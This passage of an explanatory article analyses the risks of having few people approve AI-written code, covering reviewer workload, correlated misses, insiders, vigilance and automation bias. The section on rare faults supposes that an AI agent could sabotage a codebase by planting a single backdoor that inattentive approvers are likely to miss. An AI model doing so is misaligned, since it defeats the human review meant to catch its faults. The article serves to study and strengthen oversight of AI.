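# Risks of concentrating review of AI output in very few human hands

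## What it means for a few people to approve most AI output

Organisations that use AI to write software, run experiments or draft documents usually want a person to approve the work before it takes effect. Review is concentrated to the extent that a small share of people gives a large share of those approvals. Long before AI, a few senior engineers often approved most of a software team's changes. This has become a safety question because AI systems now produce work faster than people can read it. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging in May 2026. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up with what Claude generates.

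A reviewer examines a piece of work before it takes effect. An approver is a person whose consent the work needs before it can take effect, and who may or may not review it carefully. Engineers use the term rubber-stamping for approving work as a formality, with little or no inspection. The difference between reviewing and approving matters because, as *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) points out, code review is the main human check between an AI agent's output and deployed software, and it only works if reviewers keep examining the code carefully.

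### From request to release

Suppose an engineer at an online shop learns that the checkout page rejects some valid postcodes. The engineer describes the fault to a coding agent, a program in which a language model edits files and runs commands by itself. The agent finds and changes the relevant files, then opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that colleagues can read and discuss before anyone merges it into the main version of the code. What happens next varies by company. One example is the set of rules that GitHub, a widely used code-hosting service, publishes for its own agent, Copilot.

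Automated tests come first. By default, a person must look at the proposed change and press a button to start them, because the programs that run the tests may have access to passwords and other secrets. Administrators have been able to turn this step off since March 2026. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes the setting as trading some security for faster feedback.

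An AI reviewer, a model that comments on proposed work, can then go through the change. According to GitHub, Copilot's review usually takes less than 30 seconds. By default, it only leaves comments, which do not count as an approval. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a new option that lets administrators count the AI reviewer's approval towards the number a project requires, for all files or only for chosen ones. If someone adds new edits after the AI reviewer has approved, the approval lapses, as a human's would.

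The change then goes to a human approver. If the project requires approvals, the engineer who asked Copilot for the postcode fix can't be the one to approve it, because under GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* that approval must come from another reviewer. The approver can approve the change, ask for revisions or leave the request unanswered. After approval, someone merges the code, and it goes out to customers with the next release.

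A person can stop the postcode fix at five points. The engineer can throw away the agent's draft, and whoever controls the tests can decline to run them. A reviewer can send the change back. The approver can refuse to approve it, and the person in charge of the release can hold it or reverse it afterwards. But only someone who knows the checkout code well is likely to stop the fix because of a subtle fault.

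Other AI output passes through similar checks. Anthropic describes a safety research project from April 2026 in which AI agents designed every experiment, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before a frontier training run continues. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* assigns decisions about deploying a model to a few people by design. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

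### Few approvers, overloaded approvers, no approver

People often run together three situations that call for different remedies: having few approvers, having overloaded approvers and having no human approver at all.

Approval is concentrated when only a few people can give it. In *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*, software engineer Julien Danjou writes that on most teams, one or two senior engineers are the only people whom colleagues trust to review certain areas of the code. Two such people may have plenty of time if the team produces little, but their small number is still a weakness because an error of judgement by either gets no second opinion.

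Reviewers are overloaded when they have too few hours for the work, which can happen in a group of any size and usually shows up as a queue. Armin Ronacher, another engineer, counted more than 2,500 open pull requests in a single project, OpenClaw (*The Final Bottleneck*, 2026). *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that at Meta, which has a very large engineering staff, the number of changes per developer per month rose by 51% in a year while the percentage reviewed within 24 hours fell. Neither case shows how many people do the approving, because a queue forms whenever demand for review exceeds supply, whether a team has one approver or two hundred.

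A project has no human approver when changes take effect without anyone's consent. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a deliberate experiment of this kind at OpenAI. Three engineers, later seven, directed coding agents that produced about a million lines of code and some 1,500 merged pull requests in five months. The engineers set priorities and checked outcomes, but human review of pull requests was optional, and the agents often merged their own work. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) notes that StrongDM, a software company, goes further and tells its agents that humans must not review the code. The paper contrasts this with the guidelines of OWASP, a software security foundation, and Debian, a volunteer project that maintains an operating system, which both require human review of every pull request.

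*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a poll of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI review tools, sponsored the poll. Even if the figure is accurate, it does not show that these organisations have dispensed with human approval, because a person may still review the code after the AI does.

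Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, passes on anecdotes about developers who approve whatever the AI reviewer has no real comments on, while their more careful colleagues are overwhelmed by review requests. Such a team has a human approver on record for every change, but some changes get no real human review, and the work of reviewing has shifted to the few people who still do it properly.

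### Why approval gathers in few hands

The oldest reason that reviews fall to a few people is expertise. A useful reviewer knows the code in question, has reviewing experience and has time to spare. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) treats the shortage of such people as a standing problem in assigning reviews. Habit makes the concentration worse, because where nobody controls the choice, code authors may keep picking the same reviewers, sometimes because those reviewers are quick to approve.

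Many projects then write the concentration into their rules. GitHub's *About code owners* describes a file that lists the people or teams responsible for each part of a project's code. GitHub automatically asks the owners for a review when someone proposes a change to their part, and administrators can block the merge until an owner approves. This block is meant to ensure that somebody competent has looked at the change, but it also means that no number of approvals from other people is enough to release it. If a part has several owners, approval from any one of them is enough, so listing more owners gives a wider choice of approver but does not add a second check.

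Secrecy further reduces the number of possible reviewers, especially for unreleased models and safety evaluations. When OpenAI let outsiders examine its safeguards and monitoring in November 2026, it began with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest and rules on publication. Restricting access is an understandable precaution against theft and leaks, but it leaves fewer independent people to check the work.

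Staff cuts can have the same effect, although the evidence is thin. Amazon cut 16,000 jobs in January 2026, according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), but the article does not break the figure down by role, so it is unclear how many approvers left. Rogelberg also cites a Financial Times report from March that an Amazon executive, after a series of outages, planned to have senior engineers sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies that it has such a requirement. A company that adopted one while cutting jobs would have fewer approvers, both because it had fewer staff and because only senior engineers could sign off these changes.

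The last reason is that output is growing while headcount is not. The paper on low-risk review at Meta attributes more than 80% of the rise in changes per developer to AI agents. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort in releasing software is 0.25. The elasticity would be zero if the two were useful only in fixed proportions, and it rises as one becomes a better substitute for the other. At 0.25 they are poor substitutes, and much of the gain from faster coding disappears at the stages that still need people.

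Danjou concludes that AI makes the concentration worse because the same two people sign off on more pull requests. That increases their workload, but not necessarily the concentration. If two people gave 80% of the approvals before and still do, the concentration has not changed, though each of them is now responsible for far more of what the organisation puts into use.

### Two measures of concentration

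The first measure is approval share: the fraction of all approvals that the busiest people give. List the approvers from busiest to least busy and write a₁, a₂, … aₙ for the number of approvals each one gave in some period. The share of the busiest k people is then

S(k) = (a₁ + … + aₖ) / (a₁ + … + aₙ).

On a team where ten people give 100 approvals in a month, the busiest might give 40, the next 25, the third 10, and the other seven a total of 25. The top two would then have a 65% share, compared with 20% under an even split. If the team's output and everyone's approvals double, that share stays at 65%, but the busiest approver has 80 changes to judge instead of 40. Assessing workload therefore requires the counts as well as the share.

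Data from public GitHub projects give a rough idea of how concentrated review is in practice. Yu and colleagues studied 16,895 human reviews of AI-written pull requests by 2,494 reviewers. The 400 people who had reviewed ten or more pull requests, about 16% of reviewers, gave 11,429 of the reviews, or 68%. Of those 400, 52 had given at least 50 reviews each, so about 2% of reviewers gave at least 15% of all reviews. These figures pool many separate projects and include reviews that only commented or asked for changes. Approval within one project could be far more concentrated than this, or less.

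Approval share also leaves out changes that merge without any human approval, so a team that merges most AI-written changes automatically can still show an even spread of approvals on the rest. Comparing teams therefore requires knowing what fraction of changes had a human approver, and whether the count includes approvals by an AI reviewer.

The second measure is the bus factor, the smallest number of people whose departure would leave a project without enough knowledge to continue. The name refers to how many people would have to be hit by a bus for this to happen. Researchers usually estimate it from records of who wrote which files, but AI authorship complicates this method. The two measures can give different results. If five people share approvals equally on a system that only one of them understands, the approval share looks healthy but the bus factor is one.

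### Four risks and an example team

An organisation that relies on a few people to approve most AI output faces four risks. The first is fatigue, where approvers look less closely because they have too much work, or too much of one kind. The second is insiders and capture, where an approver misuses legitimate access against the organisation or the public, or where an employer, an author or someone else who gains from approval sways the approver's judgement. The third is shared blind spots, where several reviewers miss the same faults because they have the same training, habits or AI tools, so a second reviewer adds less protection than one might expect. The fourth is loss of key people, where those who understand a system well enough to judge changes to it leave, fall ill or lose their jobs before anyone can replace them.

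An invented team of 40 engineers, four of whom are approvers, will illustrate these risks with numbers. Each approver has 20 hours a week for review, which is generous, since the median respondent in Newman and colleagues' survey of developers at a large software company reported six to ten hours. The team's AI agents produce 400 changes a week, and each needs approval from one of the four.

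## What simple models predict when reviewers are few

The example team's four approvers together have 4,800 minutes a week to judge 400 changes, or 12 minutes for each change. If the agents' output rises eightfold, to 3,200 changes a week, the approvers will have 1.5 minutes for each. Changes per developer at Meta rose by 51% in a year, and at that pace an eightfold rise would take about five years.

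Even the 12 minutes is optimistic, because it assumes that approvers spend all 20 hours reading and lose no time switching between changes or arguing with authors. With the six to ten hours a week that developers reported to Newman and colleagues, the starting figure would be 3.6 to 6 minutes. The calculation depends on total review hours rather than the number of reviewers, so 40 engineers who gave two hours each would supply the same 4,800 minutes. Having few approvers matters here only if the other 36 engineers have time for review that the rules stop them from using.

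### When output outgrows review time

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the minutes a proper review of each one takes, and C is the minutes available. A team that requires 12 minutes of review for each of 3,200 weekly changes needs 38,400 minutes a week, eight times what it has. It must accept a growing backlog, review each change less thoroughly, or revise the rule that every change needs a review.

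Suppose it keeps both the rule and the 12 minutes. The approvers clear 400 changes a week, and the backlog grows by 2,800. After ten weeks 28,000 changes are waiting, and a new change will wait 70 weeks, because the wait equals the backlog divided by the number cleared each week.

Queues also grow long before demand reaches capacity. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for work that arrives at random:

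average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × s

Here ρ is the share of the available minutes that the work takes up, c is the standard deviation of review time divided by its mean, and s is the average time the team needs to clear one change. Suppose the four approvers work as a single pool and c is 1. If a review takes ten minutes on average, ρ is 0.83 and a change waits about 12 minutes of working time. If the average review takes 11.9 minutes, ρ is 0.99 and the wait is about six hours. If it takes 12 minutes, the wait grows without limit because the team has no slack to catch up after a busy day. The team therefore could not have kept up an average of 12 minutes per change, even at the original 400 a week.

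Missed faults make this worse if the same people have to repair them. If a review takes ten minutes, and 5% of changes later come back and take the approvers an hour each, the repairs add an average of three minutes per change. The total of 13 minutes makes the queue unstable. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that mixing many quick reviews with a few very long repairs also raises c. AI assistance can therefore lengthen the queue even when it reduces the average human time per task.

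Most teams would probably shorten their reviews before they let a change wait 70 weeks. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the chance of missing a fault falls exponentially with review time, so reviewers find fewer faults with each additional minute. If a 12-minute review misses 30% of faults and unlimited time would reveal all of them, a 1.5-minute review misses 86%. If one change in 20 has a fault, the team at first misses 6 of 20 faults a week. After the eightfold rise in changes, it misses about 138 of 160.

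Meanwhile, the number of faults it catches rises from 14 a week to 22. A manager who judges review by its catches would think it had improved. Naito argues more generally that institutions see and respond to only the errors that reviewers detect. As evidence that having less time lowers quality, Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less often valid.

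The remaining option is to let some changes through unread. An approver with a long queue has a good reason to do this, since each minute spent on one change delays all the others. Bartolucci and Vivo derive the point at which review stops being worthwhile:

π* = θ/(κK)

Changes whose estimated risk of a fault is below the threshold π* get no review. K is the loss from a missed fault, κ is the rate at which review removes risk, and θ is the loss from using a minute of the reviewer's time, including the delay to everything else. With the 12-minute assumption above, κ is about 0.1 per minute. If a missed fault loses 600 minutes of work and a minute of review delays nothing else, the threshold is 1.7%, so an average change, with its 5% risk, gets a review. If congestion makes the loss from each minute of review six times as large, the threshold rises to 10% and the average change gets none.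 In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, making risky drafts more common raises the threshold from 11% to 33%, because risky drafts take more time and lengthen the queue. The model doesn't assume that reviewers are tired or lazy. Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, had already studied the same trade-off in diagnostic services, where another test improves one diagnosis but keeps other people waiting.

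Hiring more approvers helps only temporarily. The team would need 32 of its 40 engineers as approvers to spend 12 minutes on each of 3,200 changes. Naito shows that if the load grows by a fraction g each year, multiplying capacity once by a factor k postpones the overload by ln k / ln(1 + g) years. At Meta's growth rate of 51% a year, going from four approvers to eight postpones it by about 20 months.

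Naito's argument concerns patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone can submit work and no machine can establish whether it is correct. A software team is better placed because automated tests check part of the work and the team can tell its agents to produce less, although it then gives up some of the output it adopted them for.

### When two reviewers miss the same fault

How much a second reviewer helps depends on how often the two people miss the same faults. Let each reviewer miss a given fault with probability m, and let r be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if one reviewer's miss is no guide to the other's, and 1 if they always miss the same faults. The chance that both miss is

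m² + r·m(1 − m).

The m² term is the probability that both reviewers miss a fault if their misses are independent. The rest is the covariance of the two misses, which is r times m(1 − m) when both reviewers have the same miss rate. With m at 0.3, both reviewers miss 9% of faults if r is 0 and 19.5% if r is 0.5. Of the team's original 20 faults a week, one reviewer misses six, two independent reviewers miss about two, and two reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 miss about four. Adding the second reviewer reduces the share of faults missed by (1 − r)·m(1 − m), so a correlation of 0.5 halves that reduction compared with independent reviewers.

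Good reviewers lose proportionally more. If each misses only 10%, an independent pair misses 1% and a pair with r at 0.5 misses 5.5%.

Reviewers' misses can correlate even if the reviewers never talk to each other. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain a result that Eckhardt and Lee obtained in 1985 for separately written programs. If some inputs are harder than others, the chance that two programs both fail is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance in difficulty. The same algebra applies to reviewers. Suppose half the faults are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer misses 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. Each reviewer misses 30% of faults overall, but two reviewers working independently will both miss 13%, rather than the 9% expected if all faults were equally hard.

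Deference adds to the correlation. If the second reviewer copies the first one's verdict half the time and otherwise judges independently, r is exactly 0.5. Voting theorists have long used a similar model, in which members of a group copy an opinion leader with some probability. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates that model into correlation coefficients. For AI judges, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.39, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports 0.21.

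### Condorcet's theorem and why it fails here

The jury theorem, published by the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, gives a mathematical basis for the belief that more judges are safer. Suppose a group chooses between two options, one of them correct, by majority vote. Each member is right with the same probability, above one half, and independently of the others. Then the chance that the majority is right rises with each pair of members added to an odd-sized group, and it approaches certainty as the group grows. If each member is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989), among others, later relaxed the requirement that all members be equally good. The majority's chance of being right still approaches certainty in very large groups if members are better than chance on average.

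The independence assumption is much harder to drop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that votes may not be independent even when voters don't influence one another. A secret ballot prevents influence, but voters may still share evidence, concepts and methods, and misleading evidence can sway them all the same way. For reviewers of AI-written code, the shared evidence might be the agent's description of what it changed.

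Suppose that description is accurate for three changes in four, and each reviewer then judges correctly 90% of the time. For the fourth change it is misleading, and each reviewer is right only 10% of the time. Each reviewer is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of three is now right 74% of the time instead of 78%, and adding more reviewers cannot raise that above 75%. This is an instance of what the encyclopedia calls the Competence-Sensitive Jury Theorem, which says that a very large group does only as well as the shared facts allow. Simulations in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) show a larger effect for panels of three AI reviewers in which two must agree. A fault in the observations that the reviewers share raises the panel's failure rate on unsafe tasks from 0.4% to 99.6%.

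Some guarantees about a majority's accuracy still hold when its members' judgments are dependent, but they can be weak. *More, better or different?* (Arrhenius and Markström, 2024) restates a 1992 theorem by Ladha that gives a minimum for the majority's accuracy based on the members' average competence and the correlations between pairs of them. If members are right 70% of the time and their judgments are uncorrelated, this minimum approaches 100% as the group grows. With a correlation of 0.5, it never exceeds 28%, which is useless when one member alone is right 70% of the time. The majority's true accuracy may be much higher. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes that groups with identical pairwise correlations can differ widely in how often their majorities are right.

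Two reviewers catch more faults between them when their misses are negatively correlated, which may happen if one is strong on security and weak on databases and the other is the reverse. If each misses 30% of faults and the correlation r is −0.2, they would both miss less than 5% of them. A team with few approvers has fewer such pairs to choose from.

When a change requires two approvals, either approver can block it, unlike in a majority vote. The joint-miss formula is therefore more relevant for faults, but requiring a second approval also increases wrongful refusals. If each approver independently rejects 10% of good changes, together they block 19%.

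### Insiders and the people who try to recruit them

Suppose each approver independently has a 1% chance of being a malicious insider. With four approvers, the chance that at least one is malicious is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%. If all 40 engineers were approvers, it would be 33%. But if the team assigns changes to approvers at random, the expected share of changes that an insider approves is 1% in both cases.

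| | 4 approvers | 40 approvers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one insider | 3.9% | 33% |
| Changes a week that each insider would approve | 100 | 10 |
| Expected changes a week approved by an insider | 4 | 4 |
| Chance of at least two insiders | 0.06% | 6.1% |

Concentrating review makes the loss rarer and larger. Whether that is worse than spreading review across more people depends on how the harm grows with the number of bad changes. If a single hidden backdoor is enough to ruin the company, 40 approvers are the greater danger, because a larger group is more likely to include an insider who would approve it. If an attack needs many changes across the system, or if the company can absorb a small loss but not a large one, an insider who approves a quarter of all changes is the greater danger.

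The same trade-off applies to outsiders who try to bribe, threaten or persuade approvers. To control half of the approvals, an outsider has to win over two people out of four, or 20 out of 40. An employer that wants approvers to be more lenient about a launch also has fewer people to pressure when the group is small. But an outsider who needs just one approver, no matter which, is more likely to succeed when the group is large. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of recruiting at least one approver is 19% with four approvers and 87% with 40. This calculation leaves out the chance that each person who refuses will report the attempt.

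The 1% risk per approver may not hold when a team grows quickly. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States debated adding guards at nuclear plants, and Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could mean less security. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* lists the three mechanisms in Sagan's argument: common-mode error, where one failure defeats several protections at once; social shirking, where people leave the work to others; and overcompensation, where people take more risks because they feel protected. Bunn's *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) adds that hurried hiring can mean weaker background checks and shorter training. If hiring quickly to reach 40 approvers doubled the risk per approver to 2%, the expected share of changes that an insider approves would also double, and the chance of having at least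 one insider would rise to 55%.

Bunn still thinks that having more guards can help. If five guards face three attackers, one traitor among the guards is a serious problem, but one among 20 makes little difference. A larger force also has enough people for a two-person rule, under which nobody performs a critical task alone.

### What a second approval changes

In code review, the two-person rule takes the form of a second approval. If the team draws two different approvers at random for each change, the expected share of changes with two insiders is 0.01%, whether the team has four approvers or 40. That is an average of one change every 25 weeks, compared with four a week approved by an insider when one approval is enough. As before, the small team is less likely to have the problem, but the damage is greater if it does. Two insiders would be drawn together for about 67 changes a week in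 a team of four approvers, but only about once a fortnight in a team of 40.

These figures count changes that no honest person sees. When one insider and one honest approver review the same change, protection depends entirely on the honest approver's review. An honest approver who misses 30% of ordinary faults will probably miss a larger share of deliberately hidden ones.

The rule also takes time. With 400 changes and two approvals each, the four approvers have six minutes per review instead of 12. Under the exponential assumption used earlier, a six-minute review misses 55% of faults, and two independent ones together miss 30%, the same as one 12-minute review. With a correlation of 0.5, they miss 42%. When reviewing hours are fixed, the second approval therefore protects against insiders but may let more ordinary faults through. Second approvals do better if each reviewer has some permanent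 blind spots that the other doesn't share. For example, if every reviewer would miss 20% of faults however long they looked, and did so independently, splitting the 12 minutes between two reviewers would lower the miss rate from 30% to 23%.

Arrhenius and Markström reach a similar conclusion for committees. They compare one person who has the whole time budget with three people who each get a third of it and decide by majority vote. In the model, each person's chance of being right starts at one half and rises in proportion to the time they spend. The single person does better unless the group's members learn more than twice as fast as someone working alone, and the group does better at every budget only if they learn more than three times as fast. Members with different backgrounds could learn that fast by teaching one another, but having three people isn't enough by itself.

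Shirking can undo the benefit of a second approver even when time is plentiful. Suppose two approvers each relax because the other will also look, and their individual miss rates rise from 30% to 50%. If their misses are independent, they jointly miss 25%, only slightly better than the 30% that one careful person would miss. If their misses are correlated with r = 0.5, they jointly miss 37.5%, which is worse than one careful person. Nobody knows how strong this effect is in practice. Bunn shows that the result depends heavily on how shirking is modeled. In Sagan's version, each added guard subtracts 15 percentage points from everyone's effectiveness, and a force of six is worthless. If each added guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, this collapse never happens.

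### When authors choose their approver

All the insider figures so far assume that approvers are assigned at random. If authors can choose, one who wants to get a malicious change through and knows which approver will cooperate can ask that person. The risk is then the chance that at least one approver is an insider, which is 3.9% with four approvers and 33% with 40. Adding approvers therefore raises the expected exposure sharply when authors can choose, but leaves it unchanged under random assignment. Requiring a second approval reduces the figures to 0.06% and 6.1%, provided the author can't get that approval another way, such as through a borrowed account.

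Honest authors can also raise the miss rate by choosing the fastest approver. Suppose three of the four approvers miss 20% of faults and the fourth, who is quicker, misses 60%. Random assignment gives an average miss rate of 30%, but authors who always choose the fastest approver get 60%. That approver's workload then grows. If all 400 changes went to one person with 20 hours a week, each would get three minutes, and even an approver who misses 30% of faults in 12 minutes would miss 74% in three.

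Authors can also choose their approver by asking someone else after a refusal. If four approvers each independently miss a fault 30% of the time, the chance that at least one would approve the faulty change is 76%. Random assignment therefore protects the team only if a refusal stands until the author has dealt with the objection.

### The case for a few experts

A good argument for concentrating review is that some people are much better at it than others. Suppose that in a 12-minute review an expert finds 80% of faults and a novice finds 50%. Two independent novices find 75% between them, so the expert does better in half the working time. If the novices' misses have a correlation of 0.5, they find only 62.5%. It takes three independent novices, who find 87.5%, to beat the expert.

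Adding novices to an expert can make decisions worse, depending on how the group decides. If the expert and two novices decide by majority vote, they catch 65% of faulty changes, because the novices can outvote the expert. If any one of them can block a change, they catch 95%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats unequal competence as the main threat to the idea that larger groups decide better, since each less able member lowers the average but also helps cancel other people's errors. It also notes that an organisation that wants to rely on its best few members often doesn't know who they are.

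The expert's lead over two independent novices is narrow, and a heavier workload can remove it. Under the exponential assumption, an expert who finds 80% in 12 minutes finds 75%, the same as the two novices, in 10.3 minutes. If all four approvers are such experts, their time per change falls to 10.3 minutes when output grows from 400 changes a week to about 464. Each pair of novices still finds 75% at that volume, because there are 36 novices and most of their time is still free.

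At 3,200 changes a week, the experts have 1.5 minutes for each and find 18% of faults. If the other 36 engineers, nearly the whole team, each spent 20 hours a week on review, half their working time, two of them could check every change with almost seven minutes per review. Each pair would find 54% of faults if the two reviewers' results were independent, and 43% if their results had a correlation of 0.5.

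## What controlled experiments show about attention and shared errors

The models above are based on the assumptions that a reviewer misses 30% of faults and that two reviewers' misses might have a correlation of 0.5. Psychologists and software researchers have run experiments relevant to both figures. Almost none of these experiments recreated the job of approving AI output all week, so how closely each one resembles that job matters as much as its result.

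### How detection falls during a long watch

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a clock-like dial in regular steps, and report the occasional double step. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of the research that followed, reports that detection fell reliably after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

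In *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) call the decline in people's attention during monitoring tasks one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 42 studies covering 138 experimental conditions, and in the vast majority of them people became worse at telling targets from other events. The average effect was fairly large, at 0.71 standard deviations. The decline usually appears within 20 to 35 minutes, and half of it comes in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*.

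Researchers still disagree about the cause. People may lose sensitivity, so that targets and non-targets look more alike to them. They may see as well as before but want stronger evidence before they report anything, or they may stop looking for a while. Thomson and colleagues had people watch a stream of words and respond to the names of four-legged animals. Some of the other words were lures that named animals without four legs. When the researchers compared only the targets with the lures, people had grown more cautious over time but no worse at telling the two apart. Klein and Feltmate agree that very easy tests can make caution look like lost sensitivity, but they think it goes too far to conclude that sensitivity never falls.

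The cause matters to anyone who manages approvers because it affects which remedy is likely to work. Making objections easier to raise might help an approver who sees a doubtful line but has become too cautious to object, while one who misses the line because their mind has drifted probably needs a break.

Mackworth's task does not closely resemble code review, however. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that signals in vigilance experiments appear briefly, while an image in cancer screening stays visible until the radiologist moves on. Code stays on the screen too, and an approver can reread it, run it or question the author. Reviewing near-identical pull requests all afternoon is somewhat like a long watch, but these experiments can't show how much an approver's miss rate rises between the first hour and the fourth.

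### When faults become rare

Experiments on visual search are closer to an approver's job because people set their own pace. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues gave people an artificial baggage-screening task. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later researchers found the same tendency to miss rare targets in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for road hazards, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes it as difficult to mitigate.

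Inattention seems to explain much of why people miss rare targets. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) bases its conclusion on an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. If approvers are similar, giving them more minutes per change may help less than the exponential model in the last section implies, since they will spend some of those minutes thinking about something else.

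Naito applies these findings to AI. As models improve, their errors become rarer, so human inspectors miss a larger share of the errors that remain. Naito also cites Bastani and Cachon, who show that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate.

Better AI can let fewer faults through even if reviewers miss a larger share of them. At Wolfe's miss rates, if half of the example team's 400 weekly changes were faulty, the approvers would miss 14 of 200 faults. If 1% were faulty, they would miss about one of four. Reviewers become less useful, but customers receive far fewer faults because the number of faults falls by a factor of 50 while the miss rate rises by a factor of about four.

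A lower fault rate makes things worse only in some cases, such as when the remaining faults are more serious, or when a team with a good record gives its agents riskier work and drops its other checks. Sabotage, which the AI agent itself could commit, is a clearer case. A saboteur who plants a single backdoor cares only whether the approver misses it, and by Wolfe's figures the approver is four times as likely to miss it when nearly all changes are faultless as when half are faulty.

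Adding people doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51% of the cancerous ones, and majority votes of three, five and seven people missed even more. This is the reverse case of Condorcet's theorem, in which each person is wrong more than half the time, so the majority vote of a larger group is wrong more often. When 25% of the cells were cancerous, individuals did better and voting reduced the misses.

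A code review rule that lets any one approver block a change would avoid this problem. If three people each missed 51% of faults independently, only 13% of faults would get past all three. But people who are all used to seeing healthy cells tend to err in the same direction, so the real figure would be higher.

### Whether people trust AI output too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output or advice without enough checking. In aviation and monitoring tasks, people have missed problems that an automated system failed to flag and have followed its incorrect advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the bias persists with newer AI tools. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from AI. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra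 effort or if they had a favourable attitude toward AI. Someone who approves AI output is in much the same position, because approving takes one click, while refusing requires an explanation and may start an argument.

Accountability seems to help. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports a 1996 finding by Mosier and colleagues that people who saw themselves as accountable for a decision checked more and showed less automation bias. The finding is about how accountable people feel, so it doesn't show that recording an approver's name is enough. An approver whose name is on 100 changes a week may not feel very accountable for any one of them.

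Recent experiments with programmers suggest that many are, if anything, suspicious of AI-written code. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) showed 111 master's students and 14 professionals four real vulnerabilities, each with two possible fixes. Participants picked the better fix, were told that one came from a person and the other from an AI model, and could then change their minds, though AI models had written both. Some participants switched to the supposedly human fix, and a few admitted the bias, but most ignored the information. However, choosing between two fixes is easier than approving a single one, because the alternative shows what might be wrong.

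Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, used a similar deception on 32 practitioners from 20 organisations. Each reviewed four short Python files written by people, with some passages falsely labelled as AI-generated. Eye tracking showed that participants looked at the labelled passages for up to 60% longer when the code was complex. The length of their eye movements, used as a sign of thoroughness, did not change. The researchers put faults in the files but did not count how many the participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped. Labels are also likely to lose their effect in a company where AI writes nearly everything.

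Studies that do count planted errors give discouraging results:

- Physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the errors, according to a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues that *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites.
- Experts who checked AI ratings of teaching videos caught 44%, while wrongly objecting to 10% of the correct ratings. *EduPanel* (2026) reports that they caught 29% of the smallest errors and 55% of the largest.
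- In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who checked the steps of an AI agent's work missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy.

The miss rate in the first two studies was between 56% and about 75%, roughly twice the 30% assumed for the example team's approvers. The tasks differ too much from code review for these figures to replace that assumption, but they suggest it is optimistic. The display study also gives a team reason to distrust its approvers' impression that a new review tool is working.

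### What an AI reviewer's comments do to a human reviewer

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 issues across 12 small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers, nearly all of them working professionals. A third of the reviews started without an existing review, a third started from a review by ChatGPT, and a third started from a list that correctly named every planted issue, which the researchers passed off as AI-generated.

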